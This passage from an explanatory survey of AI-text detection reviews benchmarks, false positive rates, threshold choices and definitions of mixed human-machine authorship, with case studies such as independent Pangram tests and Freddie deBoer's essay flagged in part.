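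Other detectors had fairly small errors while detecting little or nothing. SeqXGPT's estimate of the share of machine-written words was off by 10 points, but it found only 4.6% of those words. The true share was about 12%, so a program that always answered 0% would do about as well. Fast-DetectGPT was off by 12.65 points with an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Su and colleagues see "promising potential" in errors of this size, but a ratio error is hard to interpret without comparing it with the error of a constant guess.

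Some of the sentence-level error figures also look wrong. DetectGPT's precision and recall imply that it marked about 8% of sentences, when the true share was about 30%. That is a gap of about 22 points, but its reported error is 10.7.

### C-HAT-Bench and the meaning of a boundary score

*C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the first conversion, from windows to documents, to Chinese text. The benchmark contains 5,000 human texts from news, law, question answering, encyclopedias and literature, and 240,539 variants that six language models produced from them. In the reference case, a model continues the first 30 tokens of a human text. In the other cases, it fills gaps in a human text, rewrites it lightly or deeply, or starts from a prompt based on it. When filling gaps, the models wrote either 15–35% or 50–75% of the characters, in one block at the end or in two to four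 scattered pieces.

For the document-level test, the researchers scored overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averaged the scores. The table shows AUROC for three of the 17 detectors.

| Detector | Continuation | 15–35%, one block | 15–35%, scattered | 50–75%, one block | 50–75%, scattered | Light rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.668 |
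| SpecDetect (zero-shot) | 0.895 | 0.777 | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.763 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.874 | 0.634 | 0.579 | 0.770 | 0.673 | 0.626 |

For most detectors, scattered machine text was harder to detect than the same amount in one block. A block can fill a window, while scattered pieces leave human words in every window. At a 1% false positive rate, SpecDetect's accuracy on the low-coverage blocks was 56.4%, which implies a recall of about 14% despite its AUROC of 0.777.

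Averaged over all 17 detectors, AUROC was 12% lower on the collaborative texts than on continuations. This average slightly understates how much detection worsened, because of one entropy-based detector. Its AUROC on continuations was 0.317, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like. On most of the collaborative texts its AUROC rose closer to 0.5, which raised the average even though its scores separated the two classes less well.

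The researchers then used two detectors to find the boundaries in the gap-filled texts. WCP scores each sentence and looks for points where the scores shift. The other labels tokens with a DeBERTa backbone, a recurrent layer and a CRF. F1 measures how well the predicted boundaries match the true ones, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the correct author of each sentence.

WCP's boundary F1 was higher on scattered pieces than on single blocks, but its agreement on authorship was lower. This is partly because WCP proposes about four boundaries per text, whereas a block at the end creates one true boundary and scattered pieces create about five. With four proposed boundaries, F1 can reach at most 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4 on the blocks and 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89 on the scattered pieces. WCP also assigns authors in a separate step, so it can find a boundary and still name the wrong author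 on either side.

The DeBERTa detector failed in the opposite way. When a model had written the last 15–35% of a text, the detector's boundary F1 was 0.004, compared with 0.341 when the model-written block was larger. It predicted no boundary in 70.9% of the texts with the shorter block. Labelling everything human is correct for 65–85% of such a text, so a detector that minimises wrong labels gains little by predicting a boundary. An input limit could have the same effect, because the texts average about 1,200 characters and a detector that read only the first 512 tokens would rarely reach a short block at the end.

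### Naming the kind of mixture

Percentages and spans both assume that each word has one author, which fails when a model polishes a person's draft. Some researchers therefore train a classifier to name the kind of mixture instead. PAN 2025, a contest in text forensics, used six classes:

- text written entirely by a person
- text that a person began and a model continued
- text that a person wrote and a model polished
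- text that a model wrote and a model then disguised as human
- text that a model wrote and a person edited
- deeply mixed text, with some parts by a person and some by a model

The example document belongs in the last class. FAID, a detector from 2025, uses only three classes (human, machine and collaborative) but also names the family of the model. RACE, from 2026, uses four: human text, machine text, human text polished by a model, and machine text that someone humanised. It looks for traces of the creator in how the parts of the argument relate to one another, and for traces of the editor in the style of short units within sentences.

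Class labels can distinguish a student's draft that a model polished from a model's draft that a student edited, even if both would be measured as half machine-written. But they don't show which parts are machine-written, and some documents fit two classes, such as a polished essay with one inserted paragraph. Neighbouring classes may also be hard to separate. In C-HAT-Bench, SpecDetect's AUROC against human text was 0.763 for light rewriting and 0.773 for deep rewriting, so its score probably can't be used to tell the two apart.

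### Seven definitions of AI text

OpAI-Bench and HACo-Det would label the same polished sentence differently, and neither is wrong, because they define machine-generated text differently. Dycke and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unstated definitions like these. They start from a text's genesis, a record of who produced each token and, for machine tokens, which prompt led to it. A definition consists of a rule for dividing the text into pieces and a rule for labelling each piece.

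| Definition | What counts as AI text | Result for the example document |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A document whose machine share reaches the labelling threshold | Human at a threshold of 50% |
| Sentence | Each sentence whose machine share reaches the threshold | Sentences 21 to 30 |
| Boundary | The machine stretches in the best fit with a fixed number of switches | Words 401 to 600, if the number is two |
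| Content | Machine sentences whose content breaks a policy | Those of sentences 21 to 30 that supply, say, a key argument |
| Intent | Machine sentences whose prompt breaks a policy | Sentences 21 to 30, unless the writer asked only for polishing |
| Membership | Wording absent from a reference collection of human text | Any unfamiliar wording, whoever wrote it |
| Authorship | Wording absent from the same person's earlier texts | Any wording unusual for this writer |

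The document definition suits a platform looking for networks of propaganda bots, while the intent definition suits a teacher who allows polishing but not ghostwriting. If the boundary definition requires five switches, as in the researchers' evaluation, the best fit for the example document must mislabel two words to create three extra switches.

To test detectors against several definitions, Dycke and colleagues collected AITDNA, a set of 362 texts by 99 writers. The writers worked in an editor that logged every keystroke-level change, prompt and model reply, so the researchers could derive the labels for each definition from the same record. For the content and intent definitions, they used GPT-5.4 nano to label whether each machine-generated sentence broke the policy, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (F1 between 0.89 and 0.93). They could not test the authorship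 definition because most participants had written only one text without help.

The table gives results for the two commercial detectors, along with the median F1 of all the detectors tested.

| Definition | Pangram F1 | Pangram FPR | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero FPR | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.932 | 15.5% | 0.908 | 11.5% | 0.743 |
| Sentence | 0.850 | 33.5% | 0.869 | 18.1% | 0.688 |
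| Boundary | – | – | – | – | 0.610 |
| Membership | 0.743 | 41.9% | 0.726 | 37.1% | 0.594 |
| Content | 0.436 | 56.1% | 0.448 | 50.0% | 0.537 |
| Intent | 0.250 | 60.1% | 0.255 | 54.3% | 0.447 |

The commercial detectors were the best on documents, sentences and membership, and the worst on content and intent. A detector can score low on those last two even if it finds every machine sentence, because it will also flag the ones a policy allows. The finished text does not contain the prompt, so no detector that sees only the text could be expected to follow the intent definition closely.

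The researchers also ran the eight open detectors on five older datasets, using the document definition and a 50% threshold, and no detector led on all of them. Simple zero-shot scores had the highest AUROC on AITDNA and CoAuthor, the two collections of real writing sessions. Trained detectors had the highest AUROC on the four synthetic datasets, some of which overlap with the detectors' training data.

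Although the logs are detailed, the writing conditions were somewhat unnatural. Participants had ten minutes for each of four texts and had to use the model in three of them. They could ask it to continue or revise a passage, but they had no chat window like the ones most people use.

A more serious objection is that the false positive rates may be inflated. Pangram and GPTZero can answer "mixed", and Dycke and colleagues count every answer other than "human" as "AI". At a labelling threshold of 50%, the example document counts as human, so a correct "mixed" verdict on it would count as a false positive. About 148 of the 362 texts count as human at this threshold, but only 95 come from the sessions without a model. The other 50 or so probably contain some machine text. Pangram's false positive rate of 15.5% amounts to about 23 documents, so correct "mixed" verdicts could account for all of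 its document-level false positives.

The researchers' choice reflects a real problem, because a student who used a model within the rules might still have to explain a "mixed" verdict. But, at least for whole documents, it doesn't support their broader conclusion that even Pangram has a high false positive rate. A fairer test would apply the 50% threshold to the share of text that each detector marks as machine-written. For the example document, the correct share is 20%.

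## Independent tests on unfamiliar text

Detector companies choose the texts for their own tests, and those texts often resemble the ones they trained on. Outside researchers have tried detectors on old web pages, scanned novels, mathematical proofs and other writing that the detectors may not have been trained on. Some of these tests are not fully independent, because Pangram Labs gave free credits to two of the teams and employs an author on a third.

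### Setting the tolerated error first

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 passages from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They matched human texts with machine versions from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper appeared in August 2025, so it covers a version of Pangram older than 3.0.

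Jabarian and Imas first set each detector's threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate (FPR). J gives a one-point gain in recall the same weight as a one-point rise in FPR, although most schools would consider a false accusation much worse than a miss.

| Detector | Recall at its best J | FPR at its best J | J | Recall at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 4% | 0.95 | 70% |
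| B | 95% | 1% | 0.94 | 93% |

Detector A has the higher J, but a school that tolerates only 0.5% false positives should choose B.

Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, which is the highest rate of false accusations an institution will accept. The institution sets this cap before choosing a cut-off score, as Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains. It can then compare detectors by how much machine text each one catches under the cap. This is the usual practice of reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate, except that the institution picks the rate. This method also avoids comparing raw scores, since 0.7 from one detector may mean the same as 0.95 from another.

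When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught machine text reliably. Its error rates on medium and long passages were close to zero however the researchers set the threshold. Of the other two commercial detectors, GPTZero had fewer false positives and Originality.ai had the higher AUROC. The open alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a Becker Friedman Institute brief on the study.

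Pangram's errors rose slightly on short passages, but it still worked surprisingly well on those under 50 words, for which GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable. The gap between Pangram's average scores for machine and human text was at least 0.9 in almost every genre, but only 0.80 to 0.89 for restaurant reviews.

The researchers also ran machine text through StealthGPT, a commercial humaniser. Pangram's miss rate stayed low, while GPTZero and Originality.ai became less reliable. The test covered only one humaniser at one point in time, but the later *IdeaLens* test had a similar result for Pangram 4. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers warned of a "technical arms race" between detectors, language models and humanisers, and advised repeating such audits regularly.

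Enforcing a low cap also requires a lot of human text. Even if all 1,992 passages were human, a 0.5% cap would allow only nine errors. If a school set its cutoff so that one of 200 old essays scored above it, the observed rate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could be nearly 3%.

### When the cut does not carry over to new text

A threshold that keeps false positives under the cap on one kind of text can fail badly on another. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers and tested them on text unlike their training data. They trained DistilBERT and one copy of RoBERTa on HC3 PLUS, a collection built around questions that people and ChatGPT had answered, and a second copy of RoBERTa on a broader mix of web text and output from older generators.

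The main test used 1,199 HuffPost articles and 3,597 articles that Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma wrote from the same headlines. The researchers cut every text at the first sentence end after 150 words. They then tested the broadly trained RoBERTa on 2,000 human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles and 2,000 written by a GPT-3 model. They used a classification threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Classifier | Training data | Test text | Recall | FPR | AUROC |
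|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Questions and answers | News | 46% | 0.08% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | Questions and answers | News | 99.7% | 43.4% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa | Broad mix | News | 48% | 0.08% | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa | Broad mix | Wikipedia | 87% | 17.0% | 0.908 |

The detector in the third row almost always scores machine-written news articles higher than human ones, but it still misses more than half of them because their scores fall below 0.5. A lower threshold would fix this for news. On Wikipedia, however, the same classifier already flags 17% of human introductions at 0.5, and lowering the threshold would flag more, so no single threshold suits both kinds of text.

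Morloher and colleagues caution that the Wikipedia test changed the generator as well as the kind of text. The change of generator affects recall but can't explain the false positives, which depend only on the human introductions and the cutoff. They attribute the false positives to the classifier associating formal, factual prose with machines. They support this with word-by-word analyses of individual articles, but did not measure how predictable the flagged texts were. The near-perfect AUROC on news may partly reflect a difference in journalistic style, because the researchers told the models to write like a reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news.

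### Using old web pages to measure false positives

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures false positives on real web pages from a control period, 2019 to 2021. The pages come from 30 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Language models wrote very little of the web before ChatGPT, so the researchers count every flag on these pages as a false positive.

The control pages come from the same archive as the later pages in the study, which makes them a better guide than a benchmark of essays or news. The researchers can also estimate separate rates for each language, text length and type of site. They then use these rates to correct the later counts. In the simplest form of this correction,

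true share = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

If a detector with a recall of 72% and an FPR of 4.5% flags 20% of pages, the estimated share of machine-written pages is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 23%. The study's statistical model uses a more elaborate version of this calculation that accounts for uncertainty in recall and FPR. Any machine-written text in the control period would make the estimated FPR too high and the final share too low.

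Pangram 4 charges by the word, so the researchers ran it on a random sample of 670 pages from each snapshot, 20,100 in all, and submitted at most 750 words per page. It flagged two pages, or about 0.01%, counting "Mixed" as a flag. With so few flags, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.036%, a range that includes the maker's figure of 0.0041%.

The open Pangram model flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 pages, but these flags were probably errors rather than detections of early machine text. Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages and marked no segment in them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 catches 96% of the machine texts that the open model catches, so if even a tenth of these pages had been machine-written, it should have flagged roughly 150 of them.

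The open model's errors also fall in different places from those of Binoculars, the zero-shot detector that the study used alongside it.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram FPR | Binoculars FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

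The open model's false positives cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. Since the two detectors make nearly independent mistakes on human text, both flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time. Requiring both to agree would therefore cut false positives more than tenfold, but would catch only 58% of the machine text on RAID, compared with 72% or 73% for either detector alone.

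### Has Pangram memorised old human writing?

Pangram's researchers collected their human training texts from 2021 or earlier. A detector that had memorised those texts could do very well on old web pages without having learned anything about style. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the pseudonymous blogger VeryFinePrint (2026) tested this possibility with 45 old books that Pangram was unlikely to have seen, because they had no e-book on Amazon and no copy on archive.org. The blogger bought the books, scanned the pages and converted the images to text.

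Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and labelled three of them AI-assisted and one AI-generated. It flagged none of the text that people had written. All four flags were for tables that the conversion software, itself an AI system, had invented on blank pages, including one in Chinese in a novel called *Double Duty Nurse*.

The test found no false positives in 8,029 segments. This is good evidence that Pangram does not mostly rely on recognising old texts from memory. If it did, these books should have produced many false positives. The result is weaker evidence for the advertised rate of 1 in 10,000. Fewer than one false positive would be expected at that rate, but a true rate of 1 in 3,000 could also have produced none, and segments from the same book are not independent trials. VeryFinePrint published the test in July 2026, two weeks before Pangram 4 came out, and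 did not state which version it used.

Two smaller tests are consistent with these results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts from RAID through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither flagged any, though with a sample that small the true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. Both caught every text newly generated with language models for the study. In one comparison in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero flagged four of 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged one.

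### Machine text that Pangram 4 misses

Pangram 4 rarely labels human writing as machine-generated in these tests, but it misses much more machine text than you would expect from its maker's figures. The web-page researchers ran it on 2,782 machine-written texts in eight languages other than English, including Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Urdu. It caught 70.8%, compared with 36.3% for the open Pangram model and 15.1% for Binoculars.

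Pangram missed 1.24% of machine texts in its own test in 18 languages, but 29% in this outside test. Part of the difference probably comes from the age of the generators. The machine texts in the outside test date from around 2023, and Pangram has previously accepted lower recall on old generators to avoid false positives. If so, the 70.8% recall is a poor guide to how well Pangram detects text from current models, though it still matters for anyone studying what people published in 2023.

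The same explanation may apply to English. Judging by the overlap figures, Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the sample from RAID, which includes many old generators, and about 93% of the texts that people wrote with a current model's help in AITDNA, the collection of logged writing sessions. Both Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the labelling threshold.

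### Mathematical proofs

For *SnapJudge*, researchers removed proofs and ordinary paragraphs, one at a time, from scientific papers of 2019 to 2021 and asked one of 15 language models to write the missing passage in the style of the paper. Five of the 15 were frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results can't be explained by old generators.

The detectors received each passage in up to three forms: its LaTeX source (the typesetting code in which mathematicians write their papers), the text that a program extracted from the finished PDF, and an image of the page.

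Extracting text from a PDF damages formulas because the file mainly records where each character sits on the page. The LaTeX source of a fraction marks a + b as the top and c as the bottom, but the extracted text may read "a + b c", with no sign of division. Exponents and subscripts can also end up as loose characters in the wrong order. A detector that reads the extracted text misses both the formula's meaning and the author's choices about notation and layout.

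The table shows the share of frontier-model passages that each detector caught. "Recalibrated" means the researchers ignored Pangram's labels and set their own threshold on its AI assistance score, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Input | Proofs | Ordinary paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, own labels | LaTeX | 36.3% | 79.7% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32.4% | 69.4% |
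| Pangram 4, recalibrated | LaTeX | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Pangram 4, recalibrated | Extracted text | 65.6% | 87.1% |
| Specialised text detector | Extracted text | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| SnapJudge | Page image | 91.8% | 92.8% |

Damage from text extraction explains only a small part of Pangram's low score on proofs. Going by its own labels, Pangram caught barely more machine-written proofs from the original LaTeX than from the extracted text. Its scores separated human from machine proofs quite well in LaTeX, but its standard threshold was far too strict for this kind of writing, the same problem the RoBERTa classifier had with news. After the researchers corrected the threshold, extraction made a clear difference, with recall 22 points lower on extracted text than on LaTeX.

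The recalibrated figures are rough. To save money, the researchers scored only 3,000 human passages with Pangram, so a 0.1% false positive rate allows three errors and the threshold depends on a handful of passages. They also chose the threshold using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's own labels, which use the company's strict threshold, wrongly flagged only one of the 3,000.

Using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn page images into text did not help. Pangram's recall on proofs fell to 25.0% with its own labels and to 50.0% after recalibration. OCR software can insert symbols typical of language models into human text, which forces the cutoff score up. The scanned books had a cruder version of the same problem.

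The specialised detectors had an advantage because they had trained on proofs from similar papers, written by the same 15 models. When the researchers left one model out of training and tested a smaller SnapJudge on it, recall on proofs fell by 6.8 points on average. The gap between the specialised detectors and Pangram on extracted text is much larger. The specialised detectors are also poor at distinguishing light editing from full generation. Even at a very strict threshold, they flagged 17% to 42% of the peer reviews that people had written and a model had polished.

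The formulas contained evidence of authorship. Recall dropped sharply when the researchers deleted the mathematics from the LaTeX passages or replaced it with a placeholder. The detectors also caught most machine-written proofs that a strong language model had judged correct, so they were not just detecting mistakes.

### General language models as detectors

Until recently, chatbots were bad at telling whether a machine wrote a text, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that this has changed. The researchers gave 72 general models the same prompt and a single document, with no examples, tools or web access. Each model had to judge who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas, quote its evidence, and estimate the share that came from AI.

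The comparison covered ten of the models and 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents, the same as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written documents in English, and Pangram flagged none. The next table gives accuracy on prose for a sample of 860 documents.

| Detector | Human ideas and prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas and prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
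|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 56.0% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.5% | Not scored |

Every general model does worst on the last column. It includes human texts that a model had only polished, and the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The researchers count all of these texts as AI prose, but Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. The researchers therefore did not score Pangram on this column, so the finding that general models match Pangram applies only to the three easier columns.

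Nobody trained these models for detection, but their accuracy closely tracks their general ability. Among 61 models scored on a standard capabilities index, the correlation was 0.94. In the sample, the ideas and the prose can each come from a human or an AI, so guessing gets both right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and the best current models reach about 91%. The correlation doesn't show which part of general ability matters. Newer models are larger, are trained on more text and reason for longer, and any of these could help.

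Public benchmarks may be in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. The general models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of them. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human, about 50 times its rate on the older human documents. Pangram's labels were the only reference, so either detector could be wrong about those articles. On 200 new stories, where the researchers had better evidence of authorship, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

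A general model might also label a text human just because a date shows that it is older than language models. Claude Opus 5.5 used a text's age as evidence in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three frontier models they checked changed at most four of 190 verdicts, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice.

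GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its standard price. One of the study's authors, Bradley Emi, is from Pangram Labs, though the price comparison does not favour his company. In an earlier test, published in September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI also found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

### Which tests looked inside the document

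Nearly all of these tests checked one verdict per text, including those on Pangram 4, which labels individual segments.

| Test | Pangram version | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Before 3.0 | Whole passages |
| Scanned books | Before 4 | Segment labels, on human text only |
| Control web pages | 4 | Whole pages, plus segment labels on the 1,593 pages that the open model had flagged |
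| Mathematical proofs | 4 | Whole passages |
| General models | 4.1 | Whole documents, from the share of text that Pangram marked as AI |

Morloher and colleagues also scored only whole texts. The general models and a variant of SnapJudge estimate what share of a text a machine wrote, but they don't mark which parts.

The book scans come closest to testing span-level output. In a book that a person wrote alone, any segment Pangram labels machine-written is an error, so the scans measure false alarms segment by segment. They can't test whether Pangram finds a machine-written paragraph in a human chapter or marks its boundaries correctly. That requires mixed texts with a reliable record of who wrote each part, such as the logged sessions in AITDNA. The web-page researchers ran Pangram 4 on AITDNA, but they recorded only whether it flagged each text.

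## An essay judged human as a whole and machine-written in part

A detector can label the same passage differently depending on how much of the surrounding text is submitted with it, and a test that gives each document one verdict can't show this. The essayist Freddie deBoer describes such a case, from July 2026, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026). Someone accused him of using AI for an essay he had published about a year earlier, and pointed to its section on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. Pangram labelled that section, about 300 words long, 100% AI with high confidence, and deBoer got the same result when he checked it himself. He then paid for a licence and submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, which Pangram labelled 100% human, again with high confidence. When he cut the Coates section into pieces, Pangram labelled those 100% human too.

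deBoer says that no language model has written or edited anything he publishes. The essay dates from about 2025, so its age can't prove this. But Pangram made at least one mistake whoever wrote the section. If deBoer wrote it, the AI label was wrong. If a model wrote it, Pangram missed it inside the essay and again in the pieces. One mistake is a simpler story than several, which favours deBoer, though only weakly, because misses are the more common error. Emi and colleagues tuned version 3.1 to make false positives five times less likely than misses.

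He also moved passages between documents. Pangram labelled AI text inside human writing as 100% human, and human text inside AI writing as 100% AI. He reported that this worked "pretty reliably" with large sections, but gave no measured rate. He also found it easy to write passages himself that Pangram labelled as AI. Because he was trying to fool the detector, these results show that it can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary prose.

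### Three meanings of "100%"

When Pangram labels an essay "100% AI", the figure is the share of the text labeled as AI, and confidence appears separately, as deBoer points out and Pangram's developer documentation confirms. Many readers mistake the figure for complete confidence.

The share of a text labelled AI depends on a threshold. In version 3.3, which was current when deBoer ran his trials, a segment counted as AI if it scored at least 0.75 and as human if it scored 0.25 or less. A short text with a single score was therefore labelled 100% AI at 0.76, but 0% AI and 100% AI-assisted at 0.74.

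This probably also explains the many results of exactly 100%, which made deBoer suspicious too. Version 3.1 divided only texts of more than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Pangram says that a later change to the segmentation method, in version 3.3.1, affected only documents of over 450 words. The Coates section is shorter than both limits, so it presumably got one label for all its words.

To show how easily the percentage can be wrong, deBoer took a 239-word paragraph he had written in 2017 and added 71 words by ChatGPT. The correct share is 71/310, or 23%, which a single label can't express. The added text is just under 75 words, the finest resolution Emi and colleagues give for version 3.1, so the percentage is much coarser than it looks, at least on short texts.

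Whether the verdicts contradict each other depends on what "100%" means.

| Reading of "100%" | Essay human, section AI | Section AI, all its pieces human |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words | Can't both be true | Can't both be true |
| Confidence, given only the text submitted | Both can be reasonable | Both can be reasonable |
| Score beyond a threshold | Both can be true | Both can be true |

If the score is read as a share of words, which is the official interpretation, deBoer is right. Had a model written only that section, the essay should have scored 94% human and 6% AI.

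The scores behind the two verdicts differ by at least half the scale, because a score must be at least 0.75 to count as AI and at most 0.25 to count as human. A small shift across a cutoff therefore can't explain the disagreement. If each verdict is read only as the score of its own input, the two don't contradict each other, but that is a weak defence when the scores are so far apart.

A judge's confidence also depends on the amount of text, because more text provides more evidence. Suppose a judge believes that models write 1% of essays in full and people write the rest. The Coates section consists of three 100-word pieces, and a model is 7 times as likely as a person to produce the text of each one. For one piece, the odds of machine authorship are 7 to 99, or about 7%. For the three together, they are 343 to 99, or 78%. If a person is 1.2 times as likely as a model to produce the text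 of each of the other 47 pieces, the probability that a model wrote the essay falls below 0.1%. The judge can therefore consistently call each of the three pieces human, the section machine-written and the whole essay human.

The example assumes that the essay has one author. A judge that allowed for a machine-written insert would give the other 4,700 words much less weight, and Pangram is partly meant to find such inserts. Reversals should also be rare, because a judge that is rightly 99% sure a model wrote a section should become 99% sure of the opposite after more evidence only about once in a hundred cases.

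### What could have produced the pattern

Pangram has published enough about the 3.x versions to suggest four causes, but nobody outside the company can confirm which of them operated here.

| Possible cause | Documented | Inferred for deBoer's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Window placement | The system scores overlapping windows and looks more closely where a score is uncertain or neighbours disagree | All the windows around the section scored as clearly human, so no closer look followed |
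| Surrounding text | The model gives each window a single score | Human text in the same window lowered the score |
| Short input | Version 3.1 needs at least 75 words, and its scores lean towards "human" | The pieces held too little evidence to overcome that lean |
| Smoothing | The system merges similar windows, removes outliers and makes labels slow to switch | One AI segment in a long human essay lost its label |

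Window placement and smoothing can explain only why the essay and the section got different results, because the system didn't divide the shorter texts into windows. Short input can explain only why the pieces' results differ from the section's.

Dilution alone doesn't seem to explain the human label either. The section would fill about 40% of a 750-word window, so a score that averaged the AI involvement in the window would be about 0.4, which means lightly AI-assisted, not human. Some other effect of the context, or the smoothing, would also have to contribute. Submitting the section with more and more of the essay around it, and recording the scores instead of the percentages, would help to separate these causes. This test can no longer be run on Pangram 3, the version deBoer used, which was available only until 30 September 2026, according to The Decoder.

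Pangram does not seem to have responded publicly to deBoer's post. The company acknowledges in its model cards that its error rate is not zero and promises to take reports of false positives seriously. Max Spero, its chief executive, told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that mistakes are more likely when there is little text to evaluate. This explanation fits the 300-word section better than the trials with large sections.

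### Choosing the passage changes the error rate

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human passages, about the rate that Masrour and colleagues report for version 3.3 on poetry. An accuser who picks one passage in advance has a 0.5% chance of a false flag. An accuser who cuts an essay into 20 passages and submits each of them has a much higher chance of at least one. If the errors are independent, it is

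1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A flag found by searching a whole essay is also weaker evidence than a flag on a passage picked in advance. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written passages and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, a flag on a passage picked in advance is 180 times as likely when a model wrote it as when a person did. When all 20 passages are searched, an essay with one machine-written passage produces at least one flag about 91% of the time, against 9.5% for a wholly human essay, so a flag is only about ten times as likely. The accuser's screenshot doesn't show whether the passage was picked in advance or found by searching.

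Errors within one essay are probably not independent. The risk would stay at 0.5% if they always occurred together. The 9.5% figure is close to the worst case for an average writer.

In *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*, Spero gave the podcaster Patrick McKenzie a much lower false positive rate, about one in ten thousand. At that rate, searching 20 passages gives a 0.2% chance of a false flag, so searching a single essay is unlikely to explain deBoer's case. But an accuser can also choose among essays. If a writer has 500 essays of 16 passages each, there are 8,000 passages to search, and the chance of at least one false flag is 55%. An honest accuser would report how many passages they tried, or divide the tolerated error rate by that number.

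Critics of detectors select their cases too. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, describes publicised false positives that looked doubtful when others checked them. One academic said that her papers from 2016 and earlier scored as 100% AI. A reader traced her screenshot to an abstract of about 200 words, which Pangram did flag, but Whitcomb disputes that it dates from before language models. An article in the *Pan African Review* argued that detectors are biased against African writers. A blogger then ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none, and found that the share of flagged articles rose steeply in later years. With a sample of 150, the false positive rate could still be about 2%, but this is far too low to explain the later rise.

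Whitcomb also submitted 80,000 words of his own, including two unpublished novels he wrote years before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of them. If he submitted the novels whole, his test resembles deBoer's whole essay, which Pangram also labelled human, and provides little evidence about excerpts. The rates he takes from the Pangram 4 report for texts of 50 to 99 words, about 0.02% false positives and 1.5% misses, are more useful for excerpts. At 0.02%, a search of 20 such passages would have a 0.4% chance of a false flag.

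### Later trials, and whether a percentage can show provenance

Nobody seems to have repeated deBoer's trials on Pangram 4, which came out ten days after his post. The closest equivalent is a set of trials in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, by Olivier Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor at Paris Nanterre University. He reproduces two reports from November 2026, both generated by version 4.1.

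Las Vergnas reordered the paragraphs of an English text that a language model had written. The share judged to be AI fell from 89% to 65% with one order and 79% with another, although the correct answer was 100% each time. Removing four subheadings from a machine-made French translation lowered its share from 50% to 32%, but this result counts for less because Pangram's model card excludes AI translations. He also had GPT paraphrase one human-written text several times, and the verdicts ranged from entirely human to entirely AI. Three abstracts that a model had generated directly stayed at 100% AI through changes to their syntax, punctuation and sentence length. He presents these as exploratory trials and does not derive an error rate from them.

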